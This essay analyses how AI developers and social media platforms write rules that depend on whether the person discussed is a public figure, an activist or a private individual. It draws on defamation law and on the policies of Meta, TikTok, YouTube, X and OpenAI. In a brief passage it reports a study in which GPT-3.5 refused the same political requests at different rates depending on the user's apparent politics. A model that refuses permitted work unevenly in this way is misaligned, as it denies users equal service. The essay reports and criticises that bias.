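# Behavior rules keyed to vague social categories of the people discussed

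## Rules that depend on who is being discussed

Companies that build AI models or run online platforms write rules about what a model may produce or a user may post about other people. Many of these rules treat everyone alike. A ban on publishing home addresses, for example, can apply equally to a president and a plumber. Other rules depend on the standing of the person discussed. They allow harsher comment on a "public figure", add protection for an "activist", or call for care with anyone "influential". A label that a rule depends on in this way is a status category.

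Suppose an AI model follows an invented rule that permits satire of public figures but forbids ridicule of private individuals, and a user asks it for a limerick mocking how someone behaved during a flood. If the target is a head of state, the model writes the limerick. If the target is the user's neighbour, who holds no office and has never appeared in the news, the model declines. But the target could also be a woman who chairs a local campaign against building on the flood plain. She speaks at council meetings and the regional paper has quoted her a dozen times, but nobody forty miles away has heard of her. Under the rule's wording, the model could write the limerick, decline, or write one about her campaign that leaves out her marriage and her looks.

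### The person discussed and the user

In that example, the user types the request, and the person discussed is the target of the limerick, who usually takes no part in the conversation and may never learn of it. These status rules depend on the person discussed, so a head of state who asks for a limerick about a plumber should get the same answer as anyone else.

A model's refusals can also depend on who the user is. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5, a long-superseded OpenAI model, short biographies of invented users and followed each with a sensitive request. The model refused conservative-leaning political requests 76% of the time for liberal users and 44% of the time for conservative users. A developer could completely fix this uneven treatment of users and still have a model that treats the people users discuss unevenly.

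Rules based on a person's status can reduce or increase that person's protection. The most familiar kind gives powerful people less protection, because citizens need to be able to criticize and mock those who govern them. A second kind gives more protection to people whose work exposes them to abuse, such as activists and journalists, who rarely have a press office or a security detail. Meta's "limited scope public figure" category, which covers people known mainly for activism or journalism, or famous through no choice of their own, is an intermediate category of this kind. Some rules also require extra caution with politicians, because a forged quotation or fake photograph of a candidate can mislead voters.

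Calling someone a politician may make a model readier to write satire about them and less ready to produce a realistic image of them, so the labels can't be ranked on a single scale from protected to unprotected. The flood campaigner's case is harder because two labels fit her about equally well. Calling her a "public figure" would reduce her protection from ridicule, while calling her an "activist" might increase it.

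### The legal origin of the categories

Much of this vocabulary comes from American defamation law, the law on false statements that damage a reputation. The modern doctrine began in 1964 with the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*. The newspaper had printed an advertisement supporting Martin Luther King that got several details wrong, such as saying he had been arrested seven times when the true number was four. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, won $500,000 in the state courts, although the advertisement never mentioned him. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment and held that a public official can recover damages for a falsehood about his official conduct only if he proves "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the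 publisher acted out of spite.

In a footnote to its original decision, the Court declined to decide how far down the ranks of government employees the term "public official" reaches. Three years later the justices extended the actual-malice requirement to public figures who hold no office. In 1971 a plurality proposed abandoning status as the test and applying the requirement to any statement on a matter of general interest, whoever the statement was about.

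The Court rejected that approach in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), and its reasons are the basic case for status rules of any kind. A test of topic would force judges to decide, publication by publication, which subjects deserve public attention, and the Court doubted the wisdom of giving them that job. A test of status lets them ask about the person instead. The Court gave two reasons for treating public people differently. Officials and public figures usually have better access to the media, so they can answer a lie, and most have chosen a role that invites scrutiny. The Court gave more weight to the second reason and admitted that neither holds in every case.

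Besides public officials, the opinion describes these kinds of public figure:

- All-purpose public figures have such wide fame or influence that they count as public in every context.
- Limited-purpose public figures have entered a particular controversy, usually in order to influence its outcome, and count as public only on that subject.
- Involuntary public figures reach the status through no purposeful action of their own. The Court thought that real examples "must be exceedingly rare".

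Everyone else is a private individual. Each state may set a lower standard for holding publishers liable to private individuals, as long as it requires some fault.

Elmer Gertz was himself hard to classify. He was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had shot dead. A magazine of the far-right John Birch Society falsely called Gertz a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. He had published several books and served as an officer of civic groups. The federal appeals court thought his stature undermined the assumption that he was not a public figure, but it decided the case on other grounds. The Supreme Court considered the same biography and found it "plain" that he was not one, because none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, he had never discussed the litigation with the press, and his only part in the affair was representing a client.

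Strasser (2013), in *A Family Affair?*, argues that the Supreme Court has never agreed on a clear method for deciding who counts as a public figure, and that confusion and inconsistency in the lower courts followed. His example is the involuntary public figure, and the text of *Gertz* supports his argument. One passage describes limited-purpose public figures as people who thrust themselves into a controversy. A later passage adds people who are "drawn into" one, which sounds much less voluntary and would cover many more people.

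It is also unclear how widely known someone must be to count as a public figure. In March 2023 a federal court in Georgia ruled that a man involved in obstacle course racing was a limited-purpose public figure in his suit against a journalist who covers the sport, though few people outside the sport could name anyone in it. The ruling is described by the University of Georgia School of Law's First Amendment Clinic, which helped to defend the journalist. McCann and Chavez-Salinas (2026), in *The Gist of It*, worry that courts will apply the status too broadly in college sports as well, where athletes now earn money from endorsements and social media and more people recognize them. They want courts to resist doing so, because a little-known player has few ways to answer a false story.

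The *New York Times* wrongly placed Kai Spears, a University of Alabama basketball player, in a car at the scene of a fatal shooting, and fans called him a murderer when his team next played. In August 2026 a jury awarded him $9.25 million, which the judge cut to $4.75 million (Bill Grueskin, *How the New York Times lost a defamation trial*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). The *Times* calls the story an honest mistake. An honest mistake, even a careless one, is a complete defence if the plaintiff is labelled a "public figure", but a private plaintiff can sometimes win by showing carelessness alone.

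The doctrine remains in force. In June 2026 the Supreme Court turned down law professor Alan Dershowitz's request to revisit *Sullivan*, as Law360 reported in *High Court Rejects Dershowitz's Appeal To Revive CNN Suit*. The doctrine doesn't bind AI developers deciding what a model should write, but they have borrowed its terms and face the same difficulty with them.

### Borderline cases

"Public figure" is vague in the philosopher's sense: it clearly applies to some people, clearly doesn't apply to others, and has borderline cases in between. More information doesn't necessarily settle the borderline cases. A reader could learn every fact about the flood campaigner and still not know whether to call her a public figure. The judges who considered Gertz agreed on what he had done but disagreed about whether it was enough to make him a public figure.

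Status categories such as "public figure" are vague partly because they are matters of degree. If a person with ten million followers is a public figure, then surely one with 9,999,999 is too, and repeating that step leads to somebody with forty followers, with no obvious place to stop. The categories are also vague because they combine several properties: fame, power, a choice to seek attention, and the means to answer back. A head of state has all four and an ordinary neighbour has none, but other people have only some. A campaigner chose attention but has little power, a teenager whose clumsy dance went viral has fame without having chosen it, and a senior civil servant may have great power and no fame. Two careful readers can agree on all the facts about such a person and still reach opposite rulings because they weigh these properties differently.

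A rule-writer can replace the vague word with a countable threshold, such as 100,000 followers or fifty news articles in a year. Anyone can check the result, and two checkers will agree. But the threshold will misclassify some people near the line and sometimes people far from it, since a follower count includes a teenager who posts dance videos and excludes an appeal judge with no account. People can also buy followers. The rule-writer can instead use a flexible standard, such as "consider how prominent the person is and whether they sought attention". This can give sensible answers about both the teenager and the judge, but the answers can vary with who applies it, and the person discussed can't predict them.

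Legal theorists call this the choice between rules and standards, and *Gertz* uses both. The justices refused to weigh press freedom against reputation afresh in every libel case, because that would lead to "unpredictable results and uncertain expectations". They preferred broad rules, even though such rules treat unlike cases alike. Yet they gave judges a flexible standard for deciding who is a limited-purpose public figure, which is to look at the nature and extent of a person's part in a controversy. Applying the label therefore takes judgment, though its consequences are fixed in advance. McKechnie (2013) compares sorting plaintiffs this way to nailing a jellyfish to a wall, and uses the Court's own phrase about unpredictable results to criticize it.

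Courts can make a standard more definite over time because judges publish their reasons, later judges follow them, and the losing side can appeal. A model ordinarily has no record of how it treated the same person yesterday. A threshold test is also hard to apply, because a model without a search tool can't look up this year's article count and has to estimate it from its training data.

### Where a rule can act

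A status rule can enter an AI system at several points, and vagueness causes different trouble at each.

- A training document is a written account of how a model should behave, which the developer uses in training. The model absorbs the status category as a habit of judgment, and its ruling on a borderline person depends on what it has learned to associate with the name. Changing the habit takes more training.
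- A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer, or a company using the developer's model, places ahead of the conversation. Staff can rewrite it in minutes, but the model still has to interpret words like "influential".
- A moderation classifier is a separate model that labels text or images as allowed or not allowed under a policy. It can screen the request, the answer or both, and it may have only a few sentences from which to judge who someone is.
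- A list of names works by simple matching. Nothing is vague when the program runs, because whoever compiled the list has already settled the borderline cases. Lists go out of date, and they catch people who share a name with someone on them.

A product can combine all of these, and it is rarely possible to tell from a refusal which one produced it. Li and colleagues point out that outsiders mostly don't know whether a commercial chatbot's restrictions come from its training or from a separate component. Researchers therefore test such systems by sending requests and tallying the responses.

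### Refusal rate, consistency and disparate effect

The refusal rate is the share of requests of one kind that a model declines to fulfil, so it depends on what counts as declining. Li and colleagues sent more than 225,000 requests and counted refusals in two ways. A keyword check detected stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a second model, GPT-4o, also detected answers that politely changed the subject. When the researchers left out the user's biography, the keyword count rose but the total number of refusals did not. Using keywords alone would have made this change in tone look like a change in refusals. The rate depends just as much on which requests are tested. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused for some invented users but not for others, so their percentages would be far too high as estimates for everyday use.

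Consistency means giving the same ruling on the same case across models, repeated runs or wordings. Disparate effect is a difference in outcomes between groups of people under a rule that does not name those groups. A consistent rule can still have a disparate effect, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a model may write satire only about people who appeared in at least fifty news articles last year. Of 200 local councillors, 100 are from a city with three newspapers and 100 are from rural districts with none. Eighty of the city councillors meet the threshold, and twenty of the rural ones do. The model applies the rule perfectly, so it gives the same ruling on each councillor however often a user asks. It still refuses 20% of requests about city councillors and 80% of requests about rural ones, a gap of 60 percentage points.

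Suppose the developer now drops the threshold and tells the model to judge who is prominent. The model judges so badly that it refuses at random half the time, whoever the councillor is. Both groups then have a 50% refusal rate, so the disparate effect is gone. But two users who make the same request about the same councillor get the same decision only half the time.

The 60-point gap doesn't prove that the first rule is unfair. If the city councillors run larger budgets and are better known to the people they govern, some of the gap reflects what the rule is meant to track. But the threshold is mostly measuring where newspapers are if the two groups hold the same powers. Researchers can tell these cases apart with paired prompts, which are identical except for the person or group named, so they can trace a difference in response to the name. Because a status rule is supposed to produce different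 answers for a councillor and a plumber, the two people in a pair need to have the same standing.

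## How platforms define public figures and activists

Social media companies were writing tests for these words years before chatbots became popular, because their reviewers rule on insults about real people every day. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published an unusually detailed record of how it chose its test. Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2020) is a set of slides from a policy meeting on October 6, 2020, when the company was still called Facebook. Staff had consulted 92 outsiders, including academics, human rights defenders, journalists and celebrities, and brought three possible definitions to the meeting. The choice would affect how much abuse other users could aim at a person under the bullying and harassment policy, but not what that person could post.

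### The 2020 test and its proposed replacements

At the time, Facebook treated someone as a public figure if they met any one of these conditions:

- They held a government position through election or political appointment.
- They were running for office, or had lost an election in the past 30 days.
- They had at least 100,000 fans or followers on one social media account.
- They worked for a broadcaster or news publication and wrote or spoke publicly for it.
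- Their name appeared in the title, subtitle or preview of at least five news articles or media pieces in the past two years, according to a local news search.

Facebook gave extra protection to "involuntary public figures", who had not chosen their fame. Everyone else was a private individual.

Staff listed "no documented rationale" for the 100,000 threshold among the drawbacks of this test. They also objected that it counted everyone who worked for a news organization as a public figure, however obscure, which would include a trainee reporter at a village weekly.

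One option was to keep the test. Another was to raise its thresholds and write down a reason for them. Facebook would then describe a public figure as someone who uses established public credentials and may have the "capacity to influence or communicate to large groups of individuals". The follower threshold would rise to one million, the five articles would have to name the person in the title, and journalists would no longer qualify through their jobs alone. Staff listed the use of company data to set the follower threshold as an advantage, but the slides don't include the data.

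This option also limited the list of officials to heads of state and members of the executive or legislature at state, national or supranational level. City mayors and judges would no longer count as public figures unless they had enough followers or news coverage. The condition for candidates, however, mentioned no level of office. Read literally, it would make anyone running for a town council a public figure. The winner would lose that status on the day of the win, while a losing candidate would keep it for another month.

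Staff recommended a third option. It kept the higher thresholds and added a category, the "limited scope public figure", for people known mainly as human rights activists or journalists and for people who became famous involuntarily. Someone with broader fame, such as an actor who is also an activist, would remain an ordinary public figure. Facebook's content policy team would decide case by case who belonged in the new category, and staff planned to keep a list. They expected more manual work and acknowledged that the company would remove more speech about activists and journalists, some of it arguably part of public debate.

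The slides apply all three options to seven real people. All seven are public figures under both the existing test and the higher thresholds. The recommended option keeps four in that category: Angelina Jolie, an actress and activist; Piers Morgan, a television personality; and the politicians Michelle Bachelet and Cyril Ramaphosa. It moves the feminist activist Sister Mary Mananzan, the human rights activist Samar Badawi and the journalist Anatoly Kurmanaev to limited scope.

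Jolie is an easy case, because her films made her famous. Morgan is harder, because he edited a national newspaper before he became a television presenter and could plausibly count as a journalist. Staff described him as a "TV personality", and his classification depends on that description. Kurmanaev's result under the higher thresholds is also puzzling. Once his job no longer counts, he needs a million followers or five article titles that name him, and a reporter's name usually appears below the title. The slides give no follower or article counts for any of the seven, so readers can't check the results against the rule.

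### One campaigner under three options

Suppose the flood campaigner from the earlier example now has a national audience. She has 120,000 followers on her largest account, and her name has appeared in the titles of three articles in the past two years. She holds no office and is known only for her campaigning.

Under the existing test, she is a public figure, and a reviewer could determine this in a minute. Her three titles are too few to qualify her, but she needs to meet only one condition, and her more than 100,000 followers are enough.

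She meets neither of the higher thresholds, so under them she is a private individual. The written rationale, however, supports treating her as a public figure, since 120,000 people is surely a large group and she communicates with them all the time. Facebook presented the thresholds as the way to apply the rationale, so a reviewer would presumably follow the thresholds.

The recommended option doesn't settle the campaigner's status, because Facebook set no minimum level of fame for a limited scope public figure. The name suggests that a person must first qualify as a public figure to enter the special category, which would leave her private. But the definition depends only on what a person is mainly famous for, which would already make her a limited scope public figure. It is also unclear whether opposing houses on a flood plain counts as "human rights activism". Her supporters might say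 that she defends the right to a safe home, and the developer would call it a planning dispute.

The category also has no upper limit on follower count. An activist with fifteen million followers who is known only for activism would qualify for extra protection, despite having the capacity to influence people that the rationale describes. Some of the outsiders Facebook consulted had asked it to distinguish public figures by power and influence, but the recommended option distinguishes them by the source of their fame.

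### What each status protects against

The campaigner's label determines which insults Meta will remove. The table gives the main differences for adults in Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, as of November 2026. "Purposeful exposure" means the post tags or mentions the person, so they are likely to see it.

| Does Meta remove this attack? | Public figure | Limited scope public figure | Private individual |
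|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for the person's suicide, slurs about sexual activity, threats to release a home address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calls for death, mocking of death or illness, claims about sexually transmitted infections, statements that someone's looks make them inferior | Only with purposeful exposure | Yes | Yes |
| Claims about sexual activity, harassing pranks, comparisons to vermin or filth, rankings by looks | No | Yes | Yes |
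| Targeted cursing, attacks on character or ability, expressions of contempt, claims about romantic involvement | No | No | Yes, if the person reports it |

This policy has exceptions, including one for some criminal allegations, and a post it permits can still violate Meta's other policies. Meta also gives extra protection to everyone under 18, famous or not.

A private individual therefore has more protection than a limited scope public figure. If the campaigner would otherwise be a full public figure, classifying her as an activist protects her from calls for her death in posts that don't tag her. But if she would otherwise be a private individual, she loses the ability to get some posts removed by reporting them, such as one saying she is a liar who can't read a flood map.

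Meta gives "limited scope" public figures the same protections whatever a post is about. The term describes where their fame came from, whereas the similar-sounding "limited-purpose public figure" in American libel law is tied to a particular controversy. Under Meta's rules, users may speculate about whom a drainage campaigner is dating as freely as they may attack her judgment on drainage.

Facebook's *Attacks on Public Figures* (2021) records a follow-up consultation with 79 outsiders, who disagreed about where to draw the line. A minority would have allowed every attack on a public figure. Some wanted the company to remove any attack unrelated to the figure's line of work, a proposal closer to the legal idea, and others suggested an approach modelled on sexual harassment rules. Staff instead sorted attacks by type, recommending the strictest of their options for sexual harassment and intermediate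 ones for death wishes, degrading content and attacks on appearance. Reviewers therefore don't have to decide which subjects are relevant to someone's public role, a task much like the one the Supreme Court declined to give judges in *Gertz*.

### From the 2021 launch to the current text

Facebook introduced the new category in October 2021, having hoped to do so in May. Davis, the company's global head of safety, announced the change in *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* and promised more protection for journalists and human rights defenders who had become famous "involuntarily or because of their work". Culliford reported for Reuters that Facebook would count activists and journalists as "involuntary" public figures. The word "involuntary" fits activists badly, since most choose to campaign and many want attention for their cause.

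Facebook declined to give Culliford a list of its other involuntary public figures and said it assessed them case by case. It had classed George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, as an involuntary public figure and said it would remove posts celebrating or mocking his death.

Meta later changed "involuntary" to "limited scope" in its public rules. It published a definition of the new term after a recommendation from its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its moderation decisions. The definition covers people "whose primary fame is limited to their activism, journalism", as well as those who become famous through involuntary means. It uses "activism" where the 2020 slides had "human rights activism", and that wording is still in place.

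The shorter phrase is broader. It covers the flood campaigner whether or not protection from flooding is a human right. It also covers activists for causes unrelated to human rights, and activists who campaign against rights that other people claim. Staff may already have read the original phrase loosely, since they counted a "feminist activist" under it. Meta still uses the narrower term "human rights defenders" in a separate rule on mass harassment, which protects people at heightened risk of offline harm. The campaigner could easily be an activist under the first rule without being a human rights defender under the second.

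Meta also changed its thresholds. It now defines public figures as state and national government officials, candidates for those offices, people with over one million followers and people who receive "substantial news coverage". This removes the oddity about town council candidates, but the public definition now uses a vague phrase instead of a threshold of five article titles. Reviewers may still have a number in their internal guidance, but users can't know it. The current text also no longer requires the followers to be on one account, so it is unclear whether someone with 600,000 on Instagram and 500,000 on YouTube qualifies. The campaigner still has far fewer than one million followers, but it is unclear whether three article titles count as substantial coverage.

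Meta (2023) had already used this definition, in the same words, in a January 2023 rule about users who post. Under that rule, Meta can stop public figures from posting for between one month and two years if they incite or celebrate violence during civil unrest. Meta argues that their wider influence makes their violations more dangerous.

The definition was unchanged in November 2026, but the list of prohibited attacks had changed. Meta used to protect all adults from "derogatory terms related to female gendered cursing", though for public figures it required purposeful exposure. By August 2026 it listed that protection only for private minors. A private woman can still report such an insult as targeted cursing. Women who are limited scope public figures, including activists, have lost protection from these insults because the rule against targeted cursing doesn't cover their category.

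Other changes added protection. The November 2026 text protects private adults and limited scope public figures from "harassing pranks". Its ban on derogatory sexualized images now refers to "digitally created/altered content" instead of "photoshop", and the new wording plainly covers AI-generated pictures. The UK English version of Meta's *Bullying and harassment* had neither change in August, but the US English version may already have had them, since Meta's *Community Standards* describes that version as the most up to date.

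### Definitions at TikTok, YouTube and X

TikTok defines public figures by their role, without using follower or article counts. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) reproduces its guidelines, which define a public figure as an adult with a "significant public role" and give celebrities, business leaders, politicians and government officials as examples. All other adults, and everyone under 18, are private figures. A 16-year-old whose dance went viral is therefore a private figure however many followers she has, and a reviewer needs only her age to decide. There is no intermediate category for activists or journalists. Someone who leads a flood campaign is a public figure if that counts as a significant public role, but the examples don't settle whether it does.

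Public-figure status matters less at TikTok than at Meta, because TikTok bans death wishes and insults about physical features whoever the target is. Status can still affect how widely a video spreads. TikTok keeps hostile and profane language about a private figure out of its main recommendation feed and hides it from users under 18, but doesn't ban it outright. TikTok has also used its terms inconsistently. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, preserved a short summary that TikTok placed above the full rules. The summary allows critical commentary about "political figures", while the full rules allow it about "public figures", a term that also covers film stars who have no political role.

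YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* make an exception only for debates on topical issues about people in "positions of power", such as high-profile government officials and the chief executives of major multinational corporations. They don't define public figures. Because the exception depends on power rather than fame, it may not cover debates about a singer with fifty million subscribers.

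The campaigner is unlikely to count as powerful compared with those examples. Her critics might have a stronger case under a broader exception for content in the public interest, including debates over ongoing government actions. YouTube's policy included this exception by August 2026, but the equivalent passage in its 2024 version did not.

X, formerly Twitter, lets people request the removal of private pictures posted without their consent, but under its *Private Content* policy this rule is "not applicable to public figures". The original 2021 exemption covered pictures of public figures only when the picture and its accompanying text served the public interest or added value to public discourse, and Twitter reserved the right to remove pictures meant to harass them. A snapshot of the campaigner in her kitchen would probably have failed that test even if she was a public figure. Under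 the current wording, her status alone appears to decide whether she can use the rule.

### The case for and against thresholds

Of these companies, Meta relies most on a numerical threshold, and with over 15,000 reviewers it has good reason to want a test they will all apply the same way. Publishing the threshold also limits Meta's discretion, because it can't quietly treat a favoured celebrity with three million followers as private. Its case-by-case designations have neither advantage. If the list of designated people is secret, users can't tell whether an activist is on it, and the activist may not know either.

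Reviewers counting articles about the same person can get different totals. The results of a "local news search" can vary by country, language and day. Reviewers also have to decide whether five newspapers printing the same agency story under the same title count as one article or five, and the 2020 slides contain no guidance on this.

A fixed follower threshold also works badly in small countries. Iceland has about 400,000 people, so its best-known broadcaster couldn't reach a million followers even if every Icelander followed her, and she would have to qualify through news coverage. An American who reviews vacuum cleaners might pass the threshold easily. Raising it from 100,000 to a million excluded many minor personalities in large countries but made this problem worse in small ones. Meta could set the threshold as a share of each country's population, but reviewers would then have to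 decide which country an exiled activist belongs to.

A wrong label can also protect the more powerful side of an argument. Suppose the mayor who approved the houses on the flood plain runs a town of 30,000 people. She isn't a state or national official, and coverage in two local papers may not count as substantial, so Meta could class her as a private individual. The campaigner who opposes her may be a limited scope public figure. Residents could then call the campaigner incompetent, but the mayor could report the same remark about herself and have it removed. The 2020 test would have classed the mayor as a public figure because she held elected office. The reporting requirement limits the damage because many politicians will ignore a rude post, but people who write status rules should be concerned about the politicians who do report criticism.

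Sudden fame also causes errors, because a person who gains a million followers in a weekend can become a public figure without gaining any power. An article count can also keep someone in the category too long. Under the two-year window in the 2020 test, a person could remain a public figure long after public interest had faded.

The most serious objection concerns people who become famous because they are abused. If thousands of strangers attack a woman online and five newspapers name her in headlines, a simple article count makes her a public figure and reduces her protection from those attacks, because it ignores why she was in the news. Facebook knew that this burden was uneven, since its research had found that public figures from more vulnerable groups, including women, struggled with the volume of abuse.

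The involuntary category is meant to correct this, but someone at the company has to notice the case and designate the person, and the worst abuse may come in the first few days. Even then, adults don't regain all the protection they had as private individuals before the abuse made them famous, because Meta protects involuntary public figures from targeted cursing and expressions of contempt only if they are under 18.

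These faults are a reason to treat a threshold as a presumption that a reviewer can override. Facebook's recommended option came close to this, using numerical thresholds for most people and judgment for activists, journalists and the involuntarily famous. It would work better if Meta stated whether someone must pass a threshold before the limited scope category applies, and if people under attack could ask for the designation. Meta could also tell them their status without publishing a list that harassers might use to find targets.

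## What AI developers' published rules say about public people

AI developers either leave "public figure" undefined and rely on the model to recognize one, or write rules that apply to everyone. They have mostly avoided the follower and article counts that Meta uses. OpenAI has also tried letting people decide whether its models may depict them.

### From a ban on public figures to an opt-out

OpenAI's earlier image generators refused to depict public figures. This rule protected famous people more than others, but someone at OpenAI still had to decide who was famous enough to count.

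In March 2025 OpenAI added a more capable image generator to ChatGPT and dropped its ban on pictures of adult public figures, except those who asked to be excluded. It kept strict safeguards for minors. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behavior at OpenAI, said the company didn't want to judge who was "important enough" for special treatment. She also argued that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. The Decoder suspects that competition and politics also played a part, since xAI's image generator had almost no restrictions and American opinion was turning against content moderation.

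An opt-out lets the person depicted decide instead of the company, but she first has to learn that the model can depict her, find out how to object, and presumably prove who she is. OpenAI then has to recognize her in later requests. Matching her name is easy, but a user can describe her without naming her or upload a photograph, since the new generator could take images as inputs and transform them, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). To block those requests too, OpenAI would probably need pictures of her face, which she may not want to send if she is worried about their misuse.

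Film stars have agents and lawyers to opt out for them. The flood campaigner from the earlier examples has neither, and she may first hear of the opt-out when a fake picture of her is already circulating. Suppose a model can depict 1,000 local activists, and 600 of them would object to realistic pictures, but only 50 of those fill in the opt-out form. The other 550 can then be depicted against their wishes. If the developer instead requires consent, and only 50 of the 400 who don't mind sign up, the model won't depict the other 350. The choice of default therefore changes the outcome for 900 of the activists, even though their wishes are the same in both cases.

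The opt-out is also available to the people who need it least, such as a head of state who dislikes satire. Status rules in libel law exist partly to stop powerful people from shutting down criticism, and an opt-out open to everyone lets them do so, at least for pictures. OpenAI could exclude senior politicians, but then its staff would again have to decide who is important enough. If it offered the opt-out only to "public figures", they would also have to decide whether the campaigner was famous enough to apply.

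OpenAI required politicians who didn't want to be depicted to opt out. The Decoder reports that it still blocked artists' names in prompts without the artists having to ask, though users could request the style of a film studio.

### Sora and the dead

OpenAI chose the opposite default for living people when it launched Sora 2, a video generator, at the end of September 2025. Sora blocked videos of public figures unless they had recorded themselves for a feature called "cameo", which let them choose who could use their likeness. This default was meant to protect even public figures who took no action, but at first users could still make videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after Cranston complained to his union, though a campaigner without a union might have waited longer.

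Sora allowed videos of "historical figures", and users soon made some of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate considered disrespectful. In October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of King at the estate's request. The company acknowledged a free speech interest in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. It also let other estates object.

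OpenAI had also spoken of "recently deceased" public figures without defining "recently". King had been dead for 57 years, so if his family can object, the boundary between the recently dead and the historical apparently doesn't depend on time alone. It is unclear whether the descendants of an eighteenth-century general could object too. The arrangement also favours people with organized estates, which King has but many of the people who marched with him don't. An heir's wishes aren't always a good guide to what should be shown, since a history teacher may want to recreate a scene that the family would rather forget.

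### The 2026 image rules

OpenAI released a new generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, doesn't mention public figures or an opt-out, so it doesn't show whether the 2025 list still exists. In the card, OpenAI warns that the generator's greater realism could make deepfakes more believable, including political, sexual or "otherwise sensitive imagery of real people", and says such images violate its usage policies. Under the *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, users who break or circumvent the rules can lose access to OpenAI's systems.

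"Real people" is much easier to apply than "public figures", because the flood campaigner is plainly a real person. The vague term is now "sensitive". A fake photograph of the campaigner accepting a bribe is surely sensitive, but one of her dozing through a council meeting might be a harmless joke or damage her cause.

OpenAI checks each image request at several points. Text classifiers screen the prompt before the generator sees it. A second model, trained to reason about content policies, then screens the text and images going into the generator, as well as the finished picture. OpenAI tested this system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the standard mode, the generator made 3,112 images, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them, or 22%, violated policy. The safeguards caught 658 of those, or 96%. In a slower mode that lets the model reason first, the generator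 produced violating images only 6.7% of the time, but the safeguards caught a smaller share of them, 406 out of 464, or 88%.

These results combine violence, sexual content and every other category, so they don't show how well OpenAI protects any particular kind of person. The grading method also hides borderline cases. The grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI counted an image as violating only if the consensus was that it broke the rules. A picture that split the ten judgments would presumably count as safe, although a vague rule is most likely to produce inconsistent judgments on such pictures.

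### The Model Spec

OpenAI's main rules for text are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to refuse requests for people's "private or sensitive information", including details that a web search would turn up. Models should still share facts about "public figures" that are "generally public" and unlikely to cause harm. The document defines terms such as "developer" and "token", but not "public figure".

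The category seems to matter less in the examples than the rule's wording suggests. When a user asks for the phone number of Toronto's mayor, the model should give her office number but refuse to give her personal one. When another user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, the model should list some with their contact details, although most estate agents aren't public figures. The right response in these cases depends on whether the details are for business or private use, so a model could get them all right without considering who is a public figure.

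The flood campaigner's case is harder. Suppose a user asks whether she owns a house on the flood plain, which would give her a financial interest in the campaign. The regional paper once reported that she does, and named her street. If she is a public figure, the model could say that she owns a house there, because the fact is public and relevant, but leave out the street, because naming it could bring strangers to her door. If she is a private individual, the model has to decide whether someone's property is "private or sensitive" information, and the newspaper report doesn't settle that. None of OpenAI's examples involves anyone like her.

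Other parts of the October 2025 Spec apply regardless of the standing of the person discussed. OpenAI told models to avoid "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless a user explicitly asks for it and no other principle forbids it. In the example of a permitted insult, a balding computer science professor asks the model to mock him. The wording also appears to allow a request for a cruel limerick about a neighbour, even though the user can't consent on the neighbour's behalf, but OpenAI gives no example of a user asking for an attack on a named third person.

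The rule on political persuasion depends on the audience. A model may write a persuasive speech for a general audience about any politician or campaign, but must refuse to write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. This protects the neighbour, not the mayor. The rule would therefore allow a leaflet attacking the flood campaigner if written for the whole town, but not if designed to play on the fears of elderly residents.

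The Spec also ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable ones, then instructions from developers and users. The person discussed has no place in this ranking, so she can't tell the model to leave her alone. She depends on OpenAI to protect her through fixed rules. The privacy rule is fixed, but a user can explicitly override the rule against abuse. An image opt-out is unusual because it lets the person discussed give an instruction that the user can't override.

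### Fairness "across similar situations"

The October 2025 Spec also has a fixed rule on fairness. OpenAI told models to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations", and not to discriminate based on demographic details or protected traits when helping users make decisions. In the example, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice, once under the name Mike and once under the name Maria. The model should give both proofs a 5, and giving Maria a 4.5 would break the rule. Researchers use paired prompts like this to test models.

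The two proofs are identical, so nobody has to judge whether the situations are similar, as they would with real people. Suppose the housebuilder's spokesman is about as well known as the flood campaigner, and users ask for jokes about both. A fair model should treat the two requests alike if the people have similar standing. But the spokesman is paid to represent a company and the campaigner is a volunteer, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether that difference matters. A model could label the spokesman a "public figure" and the campaigner a "private citizen", then justify opposite answers as the result of one standard. Someone would have to decide that the labels were wrong before the fairness rule could be used to detect this.

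An opt-out can also work against this rule. The spokesman's company may opt him out of an image generator while the campaigner doesn't know she can opt out. Users could then make mocking pictures of her but not of him. OpenAI could reply that his objection makes the situations different, which is reasonable when both people had a real chance to object. That reply is less convincing when one had a press office and the other had never heard of the opt-out form.

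### The October 2026 revision

The dated entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no changes to the Spec's privacy or fairness rules in its December 2025 and August 2026 revisions. A larger rewrite followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Undefined words are then less of a problem if a model has good judgment, but its use of those words is harder to check if it doesn't.

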